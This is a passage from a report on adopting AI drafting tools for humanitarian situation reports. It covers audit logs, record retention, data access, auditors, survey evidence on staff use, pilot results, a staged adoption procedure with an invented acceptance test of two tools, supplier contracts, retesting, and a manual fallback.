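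Some models also explain their reasoning in writing, and a user can ask any chatbot why it gave a particular figure. These explanations are also model output, so they can be wrong in the same way as the draft, and a model can give a plausible reason for a number it made up. An office can store explanations, and they may suggest where to look, but an auditor shouldn't accept one as proof of where a figure came from.

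A log is better evidence because ordinary software records what it sent to the model and what it received back. But if the software sent ten passages, the log can't show which of them the model relied on. If two of them gave the figure 62,000, the auditor can tell only that the model could have taken it from either. Similarly, the log of human work can show that a reviewer marked a claim as checked, but not how carefully she read the source.

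### The cost of keeping a log

Source files are cheap to store, but the staff time spent logging changes costs more. If a weekly report draws on 96 documents of two megabytes each, they take up about 10 gigabytes a year. At the ISI system's error rate, a report of 190 claims would contain about 34 that the cited passages do not support. If the reviewer changes all of them and spends 30 seconds giving a reason for each, the log adds 17 minutes to her work. Software should record the author and time of each change automatically, because people filling in a form at the deadline will make mistakes.

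An office that can't afford a purpose-built system can save the source files in a dated folder, keep the model's draft as a separate file, edit a copy with tracked changes and store the approval email beside it. It also needs to save the prompt, the model's name and the time. This wouldn't stop a determined person from altering the records, but auditors could have used such records to answer most of the questions in the Northern District audit.

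### How long to keep the records

OCHA's existing rules cover the finished report better than the process that produced it. Its July 2023 retention schedule, published by the United Nations archives, places situation reporting among the country operations files, which OCHA keeps while it needs them and then reviews for permanent archiving. OCHA keeps records of assessments it leads for the current year plus ten more, then destroys them. It keeps documentation and source code for systems it created until five years after the system closes.

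No category in the schedule names prompts, model logs or machine-written drafts. An office could file them with the country operations files, which may become permanent, or with the system's documentation. It might also delete them as ordinary drafts, though the schedule's permission to destroy drafts concerns meeting notes. The UN's record-keeping policy, as the United Nations archives quote it, includes capturing "evidence of and information about business activities", which is a good argument for keeping the model's draft. OCHA should add a category for these records.

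Keeping everything forever would conflict with data protection rules. The United Nations (2018) principles allow organisations to keep personal data only as long as their stated purpose requires. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC) is a forum in which UN agencies and other aid organisations coordinate. Its guidance, *Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action* (2023), also covers other sensitive data, which organisations may keep only as long as the purpose, the law or audit rules require. They may keep non-sensitive data indefinitely if they control access and regularly reassess how sensitive it is.

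An office could keep the prompts, model versions, hashes and approvals for as long as it keeps the published report. It could delete source files and drafts that contain sensitive information once the relevant audit has closed and no complaint is outstanding. An auditor could then no longer trace some claims completely, so the office should record that it deleted the files and why.

Data protection rules may entitle people to have their personal data deleted, which append-only storage makes difficult. The office can solve this by keeping the text in separate files and putting only a reference and a hash in the permanent log. It can then delete a file without breaking the chain of entries. But the hash of a phone number isn't anonymous, because a computer can hash every possible number and find the match.

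### Who may see the log

An edit history can be more dangerous than the report because it can preserve the details a reviewer removed. The reviewer deleted a shelter manager's mobile number from the Northern District draft to keep it from readers, but a complete log still contains it. If she records the reason for a deletion as "would reveal source", anyone who steals the log can search for that phrase to find the most dangerous details. The general log should give the reason only as "removed", and the deleted text should be kept in a file that very few people can open.

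Information can put people at risk even when it identifies no one. The Data Responsibility Guidelines (OCHA, 2021) give the example of medical facilities. Publishing their locations can endanger patients and staff in a war, but is usually less risky after a natural disaster. A log that was safe to share after a flood may become unsafe when fighting reaches the district, so the office has to review access as conditions change.

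Leaks are a realistic danger. According to OCHA's website Humanitarian Action, a 2021 cyberattack affected the US government's aid agency, Catholic Relief Services and more than 150 other organisations, and may have exposed information about staff and people receiving aid. Many humanitarian organisations struggle to detect such attacks. Soldiers or police can also seize an office's computers. An office in a conflict should therefore keep the sensitive files encrypted on a server outside the country, with no copies on local laptops, and decide in advance who can cut off access if staff have to leave. *Data Responsibility in Rapid Scale Down or Closure of Operations*, a working draft from the OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data, covers how to handle data when an operation closes quickly.

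OCHA's 2021 guidelines offer a practical way to control access. Each office keeps a register of its datasets that lists their source, storage location, sensitivity, access rules and destruction date. When staff share data, they record the recipient, method and date. They also keep a register of data incidents, and the head of office is responsible for ensuring staff follow the guidelines. An office can register its drafting logs in the same way and record each auditor's access as data sharing. The OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Data Policy* page dates the latest update of the guidelines to January 2025. The update aligned them with the UN Secretariat's data protection policy and simplified the templates, so OCHA staff should use the new versions.

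IASC's guidance describes a dashboard with separate access controls for public and sensitive information, and a log could work the same way. The public would see the sources that are safe to name, the model's name and any corrections. The developer would see prompts, settings and passages, but not deleted personal details. An auditor could see everything relevant to the claims she selected, preferably on the office's screen so that she takes no copies away.

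### Who could carry out an audit

An agency's internal oversight office can usually reach confidential records more easily than an outsider can. It could pick 20 claims at random from the year's reports and try to trace each one. Even if it succeeds every time, up to 14% of claims could still have a gap in their records (95% confidence), so testing is still worthwhile after one good result. But internal auditors work for the organisation they audit, and they may not know enough about the emergency to notice that a ministry counts households instead of people.

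Donors allocate money based on these reports, so they have a strong interest in what an audit finds, and they can write a right to audit into a grant agreement. But a donor government may support one side in a conflict, or want to know more about local organisations than is safe to disclose. Its auditors should therefore choose which claims to check, while the agency keeps control of sources' names.

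Analysts from another agency would know the emergency and the languages, and two offices could audit each other's reports with a few days' work. This is probably the best arrangement for routine checks. Its weakness is that the auditing office may need the other's cooperation the following month, or may have published the same wrong figure. After serious harm, an independent body should do the audit. The auditors who verify organisations against the Core Humanitarian Standard could trace a few claims during their visits, though they would need training to read model logs.

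These auditors should not have to depend on the developer for the records, since the audit may find that the developer's software caused the error. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* notes that no single organisation controls a model from training to use, so an audit trail has to work across several organisations even when some information is missing. The contract should require the developer to deliver the complete log to the agency with each draft, so that the agency still has its records if the developer goes out of business or the two fall into dispute.

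Residents of the affected district can't safely see the whole log, but they can ask for an audit of a particular claim. If a village committee disputes the number of displaced people, the auditor can trace the figure and explain in the committee's language who did the count, when they did it, and whether anyone changed the number afterwards.

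## Deciding whether a tool is ready for an existing workflow

An office can keep an audit trail only for software it knows its staff are using. Many aid workers already use chatbots that their employers did not choose, so an office still deciding whether to adopt a drafting tool may already be publishing text written partly with AI.

### What staff already use

*How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence in 2025?* (2025), a survey by the Humanitarian Leadership Academy and Data Friendly Space, found that 93% of 2,539 respondents in 144 countries and territories had used AI tools and 70% used them daily or weekly, but only 22% reported that their organisation had a formal AI policy. A second survey in January 2026, reported in the Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026), found similar results. Of 1,729 respondents, 95.3% had used AI for work and 23.3%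 reported a formal policy. The share with a policy was 39% in UN agencies, 31% in international charities and 13% in local organisations.

Neither survey used a random sample. The organisers recruited people through their own networks, newsletters and social media, and many respondents probably came from the Academy's online learning platform. The organisers acknowledge that such people are likely to have better digital skills and a more positive view of technology than most aid workers, so 93% is probably too high for the whole sector. The policy figure counts respondents rather than organisations, so fifty employees of one large agency would count fifty times. Some respondents may also not know whether their employer has a policy.

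The two surveys can't show much about change over time either. Even with random samples of this size, a rise of 1.5 percentage points in formal policies could easily be due to chance. The samples also differed. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using AI in 2026?* reports that more than 80% of its respondents were from the Global South, up from 75% in the earlier survey, with the largest number in Nigeria. Data Friendly Space, which developed GANNET, also has an interest in how the sector adopts AI.

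Still, unapproved use would be common even if the true figure were half as high. *Uncovering the Humanitarian and Nonprofit Sector's AI Governance Crisis* (Nhando, 2026) describes what can happen without rules. A child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, entered names and case details into ChatGPT to draft a court report, which contained inaccurate information that played down the risks to the child. Investigators found the worker might have used ChatGPT in as many as 100 cases in a year.

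In many offices, then, staff will use AI whether or not the office sets rules. An office can still test a drafting tool before deciding whether to approve it. In the meantime, it can allow staff to use an approved chatbot for grammar and for summarising public documents, and ask them to declare that use. A complete ban would be simpler, but staff who ignored it would have a reason to hide their use of AI.

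### Guidance and pilots

Most published guidance sets out rules or intentions without measuring their effects. The Food Security Cluster's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in IM* names Microsoft Copilot as the only chat tool the UN currently approves. It allows information managers to summarise and edit situation reports with AI but not to make operational or coordination decisions with it. An AI summary can still affect those decisions. If it leaves out a district, a coordinator may send no aid there, although nobody has asked a model to make that decision. UNHCR's (2025) position on responsible, rights-based use of AI is a statement of intentions.

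*How are humanitarian organisations using AI for research* gives more detail about daily practice. Edwards, Cryan and Ali-Asghar-Lokhandwala wrote it as master's students at the London School of Economics for ACCORD, an Austrian Red Cross department that compiles country information for asylum cases. They reviewed policies and interviewed a small number of specialists and organisations. They report that ACCORD uses a customised version of ChatGPT to write short summaries in English and German, and that its staff have caught plausible but false details in them. Another organisation has two people fact-check every AI-assisted text. These precautions are sensible, but the study doesn't measure how many errors they catch or how long they take. It also recommends that AI should not generate new content, which would rule out most of the drafting tools in this field.

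The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has published trial results for a similar task. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers one tool that summarises interview transcripts and another that finds and summarises country policy information. Staff using the first tool took 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts than a comparison group, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). The second tool saved 37 minutes per case.

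However, specialists had checked every transcript summary before staff saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, according to another ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. The 32% saving implies that the comparison group took about 72 minutes. Because the 23 minutes saved counts only decision-makers' time, an office planning something similar would have to subtract the time specialists spend checking, and 23 minutes of checking per summary would cancel the saving.

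The pilot also couldn't show whether decision-makers would have noticed the worst summaries, because those summaries never reached them. The Home Office found no apparent effect on the quality of decisions, but that result applies to the tool and the specialists together. EIN's *Home Office expand AI use asylum decision making after promising pilot results* notes that the summaries lacked source references, which would have made errors harder to check. The campaign group Open Rights Group warns in *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) that omissions could affect cases in opaque and unpredictable ways.

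The International Rescue Committee (IRC) tested an assistant that answers questions from people in crises, and its approach is a good model for testing a drafting tool. Annan (2026) writes in *I’m a humanitarian leader who’s all in on AI. Here’s why* that staff in four countries scored the assistant's answers for six months before any client used it. The share that met the IRC's standards rose from 52% to 77%. That was still too low, so the IRC changed its plans: it kept human review of every answer and never sent the model the most sensitive questions. Annan leads research at the IRC, so this is the agency's own account.

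### Five steps to adoption

The procedure below combines these precautions with the checks in earlier sections. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the numbers of reports and weeks are suggestions.

| Step | Evidence needed to continue | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Define the permitted use | A written list of products, languages, permitted documents and decisions that readers may base on the report | Head of office, with the data protection officer and sector coordinators |
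| Test on past emergencies | Results within limits set beforehand, from at least ten report dates and more than one kind of emergency | Head of information management, on the advice of an evaluator who did not choose or build the tool |
| Run beside the human process without publishing | Eight weeks of drafts, with reviewers' results and all staff time recorded under real deadlines | Head of office, with a veto for the reviewers |
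| Release for a low-stakes product | Three months of corrections and complaints, with no serious error after review | Head of office, while the clearing officer approves each issue |
| Extend, restrict or withdraw | Separate results for each product, and a new test before any extension | Head of office, after consulting reviewers and the organisations that supply figures |

The written definition has to cover decisions as well as documents. An office might let readers use the report to choose which districts to phone first, but require them to confirm any figure before using it to divide supplies. The office should print that restriction in the report, since a supply official elsewhere won't have read the office's policy.

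For the second step, Kumar suggests checking a tool's figures against official reports from the same day and comparing its drafts with professional reports of the same type. The office first has to remove the official report, and everything published after that date, from the tool's document collection so that the tool can't copy the answer. The office should also choose emergencies that began after the model's training ended, because the model may have learned about older ones.

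The evaluator then needs to separate what the tool missed from what it never received. Suppose an official report contains 100 figures. Of these, 60 appear in the source documents given to the tool, and 45 of those 60 appear in its draft. The tool found 75% of the figures available to it. A better model might recover the other 15, but the office can get the remaining 40 only by adding sources.

Testing a tool on one emergency isn't enough. Kumar's drafts matched 21.9% of the official figures for the Kerala floods, about four times the share for Hurricane Irma, although the Kerala result rests on only eight comparisons. The tool also needs a separate test in each language. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* applied identical policies to English and Farsi answers and found that its automated checkers scored the two languages differently.

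The third step is needed because a test on past reports can't show how people work when a deadline is close. Staff write and publish the report as usual while a second team reviews the tool's draft. If each weekly draft takes four hours to review, eight weeks require 32 extra hours, and a small office may have to borrow a reviewer from another agency.

A suitable first product would be an internal digest of public documents, with no figures on needs in the digest. A published digest is riskier because other agencies can copy it. Before moving beyond that first product, the office has to decide who will maintain the tool's sources and monitor its performance. Utkar warns that tools without a clear owner can end up as unused prototypes.

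### An acceptance test with two tools

In this invented example, an office publishes a weekly report of about 60 claims. Staff spend seven hours on each report: five on writing, an hour and a half on review and half an hour on clearance. The office tests two tools on ten past report dates. Tool A writes a draft of 190 claims in four minutes, and Tool B writes a draft of 60 claims in six minutes.

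The evaluator sets the limits before seeing any drafts. She checks the number, unit, place and date of every figure. To measure omissions, she lists 40 important facts, such as outbreaks and closed roads, that appeared in both the official reports and the tools' documents. She also plants 30 errors in each tool's drafts. The reviewers have as much time as they need.

| Measure | Limit | Current reports | Tool A | Tool B |
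|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures | 5% of those in the draft | 5 of 250 (2%), after review | 49 of 700 (7%) | 10 of 250 (4%) |
| Unsupported claims in the draft | 12% | Not tested | 342 of 1,900 (18%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |
| Important facts missing after review | 4 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Planted errors found by reviewers | 75% | Not tested | 18 of 30 (60%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Staff time per report, including review | 5 hours 36 minutes | 7 hours | 9 hours 52 minutes | 4 hours 18 minutes |

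Tool A drafts faster than Tool B but costs the office almost three hours more than writing the report by hand. Reviewers spend an hour checking sources and topics before the tool writes anything, two minutes checking each claim and three minutes correcting each unsupported one. Adding missing facts takes 20 minutes for Tool A and 30 for Tool B, and clearance takes 30 for both. In minutes, the totals are:

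Tool A: 60 + 380 + 102 + 20 + 30 = 592

Tool B: 60 + 120 + 18 + 30 + 30 = 258

At Tool A's error rate, each claim takes about two and a half minutes to check and correct, so a draft with more than about 120 claims saves no time. If the office checked only 80 of the 190 claims, the total would fall to 5 hours 12 minutes, which is within the limit. But the 110 unchecked claims would include about 20 unsupported ones, which the office would publish even though it could have found them by checking.

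If the reviewers find real errors as often as planted ones, about 20 of Tool A's 49 wrong figures would remain after review, compared with two of Tool B's ten. The current published reports contain five. Tool B could therefore improve on current practice, even though its unreviewed drafts contain more wrong figures than those reports. But with only 30 planted errors, the reviewers' true detection rate for Tool B could be anywhere from about 61% to 92%.

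Tool B still fails the test because six important facts are missing. The difference between six and four could be chance, so the evaluator looks at which facts they are. One is a cholera alert from a health ministry bulletin, which the tool couldn't read because the ministry had published it as a scanned image. The supplier adds software that reads scanned text. The office then tests Tool B on ten new dates, because retesting the old ones would show only that the supplier had fixed a known fault. If the tool passes, it can go on to the parallel run.

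An office can make a smaller comparison before it pays for a full test. CGIAR IAES, the evaluation service of an agricultural research network, took six documents it already knew well and asked ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot to each summarise every document for four donors, which produced 72 summaries.

### Contracts and training

The supplier should agree to the main terms before the parallel run, while the office can still easily reject the tool. The office needs the complete log of each draft and notice of any change to the model, prompts or retrieval software. Thirty days' notice would normally leave time for a retest, and the office should have the right to stay on the old version until the new one passes. If an urgent security fix makes that impossible, the supplier should tell the office the same day, and staff should write the next report without the tool.

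The supplier also has to report incidents, including errors that other customers find. A 24-hour deadline would have prevented the wrong allocation in the Country A example if the supplier had met it. When the contract ends, the office should receive its logs, settings and correction history in a format that other software can read. The supplier should delete its own copies once the office confirms that the files it received work.

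Nhando recommends banning the use of clients' data to train AI and gives two examples of changes that ordinary contracts may not cover. In 2023, Dropbox turned on by default, for some paying users, a setting that sent file content to OpenAI when they used AI features, and some of those users said they hadn't known. OpenAI was a nonprofit when the IRC began working with it in 2024, but by early 2026 it was a public benefit corporation with a US defence contract. An office in a conflict might therefore want new features switched off by default and the right to end the contract if the supplier's ownership or military work changes. A small charity that has to accept a supplier's standard terms should give the tool only public documents and avoid depending on it for anything staff can't write without it.

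Training can begin during the tests. In the 2026 survey, only 34% of respondents had received AI training from their organisation. Edwards and colleagues recommend training each department on the documents it already uses and having staff compare AI summaries with the originals. CARE International UK told them that differences in skill had led to uneven work. Since people can defer to a machine even after training, reviewers should have to both attend the training and find most of the errors planted in a practice draft before they qualify. Clearing officers also need training to recognise when a review record doesn't justify publication.

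### Retesting and suspension

After a tool passes testing, the office should retest it whenever the model, prompts, document sources or languages change, and before using it for a new kind of emergency. The tool could also become less accurate without any change to its software or choice of sources, because the sources themselves can deteriorate. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *The State of Open Humanitarian Data 2026* reports that 68% of crisis data across 22 operations was available and up to date, down from 74% a year earlier.

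A retest can be smaller than the first test. Suppose Tool B's rate of unsupported claims was 10%. Checking 200 claims from three or four new drafts would very probably detect a doubling to 20%, but could easily miss a rise to 12%. A small retest is therefore enough after a minor change, but a new model should go through the full set of past dates and a short parallel run.

The reviewer on duty should be able to suspend the tool without asking anyone, and the head of office should restart it only after a successful retest. The office could agree on these triggers:

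- A wrong figure that could move aid gets past review.
- The same fault appears in two reports after the supplier has said it is fixed.
- The supplier changes the model without notice, or part of the log is missing.
- Reviewers find fewer than 75% of planted errors over a month.
- The tool exposes personal data, or someone breaks into the supplier's systems.
- No trained reviewer is available.

An office can suspend a tool for only part of its work. If the tool confuses place names in one language, the office can assign documents in that language to a person instead. But when nobody knows the cause of an error, the office should suspend the tool for all its reports.

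### The manual fallback

If a tool is suspended, the office still has to write its report, possibly that afternoon. It needs a template, a folder of recent source documents, a list of people to call in each sector, and the names of two staff members who can compile the report. They should be able to produce a short version with the main changes, verified figures and known gaps. The template and contact list should also be available offline, because an internet failure could cut off the tool and the office's files at the same time.

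Keeping people who can do this work is the harder problem. Edwards and colleagues warn that people who over-rely on AI lose skills, but they do not measure the loss. In this job, the risk seems greatest for knowledge that never appears in the draft. An analyst who writes the report each week learns whose figures need a follow-up call and who will answer the phone on a Sunday. After a year of only correcting the tool's drafts, she may lose touch with those people even if she still writes well.

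The office could write one report a month entirely by hand. In the example above, this would take 2 hours 42 minutes longer than using Tool B, but it would give staff a current report of their own to compare with the tool's drafts. New analysts should write several reports themselves before they review any from the tool. Neither practice will help if managers have already cut the posts, so an agency that plans to reduce its reporting staff because the tool saves time should first count the hours needed for the monthly manual report.

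### How quickly to adopt

Annan argues that humanitarian organisations should be "all in on AI" because aid has fallen by 25% since 2024 while almost 260 million people need help. *UN agencies embrace AI as budgets fall and staff demand rises* (Smith, 2026) reports that UN agencies are increasing their AI efforts for similar reasons. The case for using AI is particularly strong for small organisations. An article in Alternatives Humanitaires cites a survey in which local organisations had to file an average of 45 to 65 reports a year to secure funding. It also cites a Norwegian Refugee Council audit, which found that re-entering financial data in different formats could take up to 11,000 extra hours. Both findings concern reports to donors rather than situation reports, and donors could remove much of the work by agreeing on one format.

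Nhando puts more weight on the people whose information agencies hold, since they can't realistically refuse. She cites a cyberattack on the World Food Programme in June 2026 that exposed the personal information of about 600,000 households in Gaza. She doesn't attribute the attack to AI, so it is a reason to protect data but doesn't count against a tool that reads only public documents. The attack would be more relevant if an office wanted to give a drafting tool internal assessments or field notes. Vinck and Pham call AI "the technology of humanitarian austerity", and austerity complicates the case for speed because the cuts that make a drafting tool attractive also remove the analysts who would check its drafts.

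If nobody is reporting on an emergency, agencies could accept weaker test results for an internal draft used only to decide where to send an assessment team. A published report, which others may use to send supplies, should still meet the full limits.

The two sides are closer than Annan's headline suggests, since the IRC spent six months testing its assistant and then kept a person checking every answer. Aid cuts are a good reason to start testing now and to assign more staff to it, but they don't justify skipping the parallel run. An office that hasn't timed its reviewers can't know whether the tool will save work. Agencies can shorten the delay by publishing their test sets and failures, as Annan says the IRC does. A local organisation with two analysts could then start from another agency's results and spend its time testing the tool on local documents and languages.
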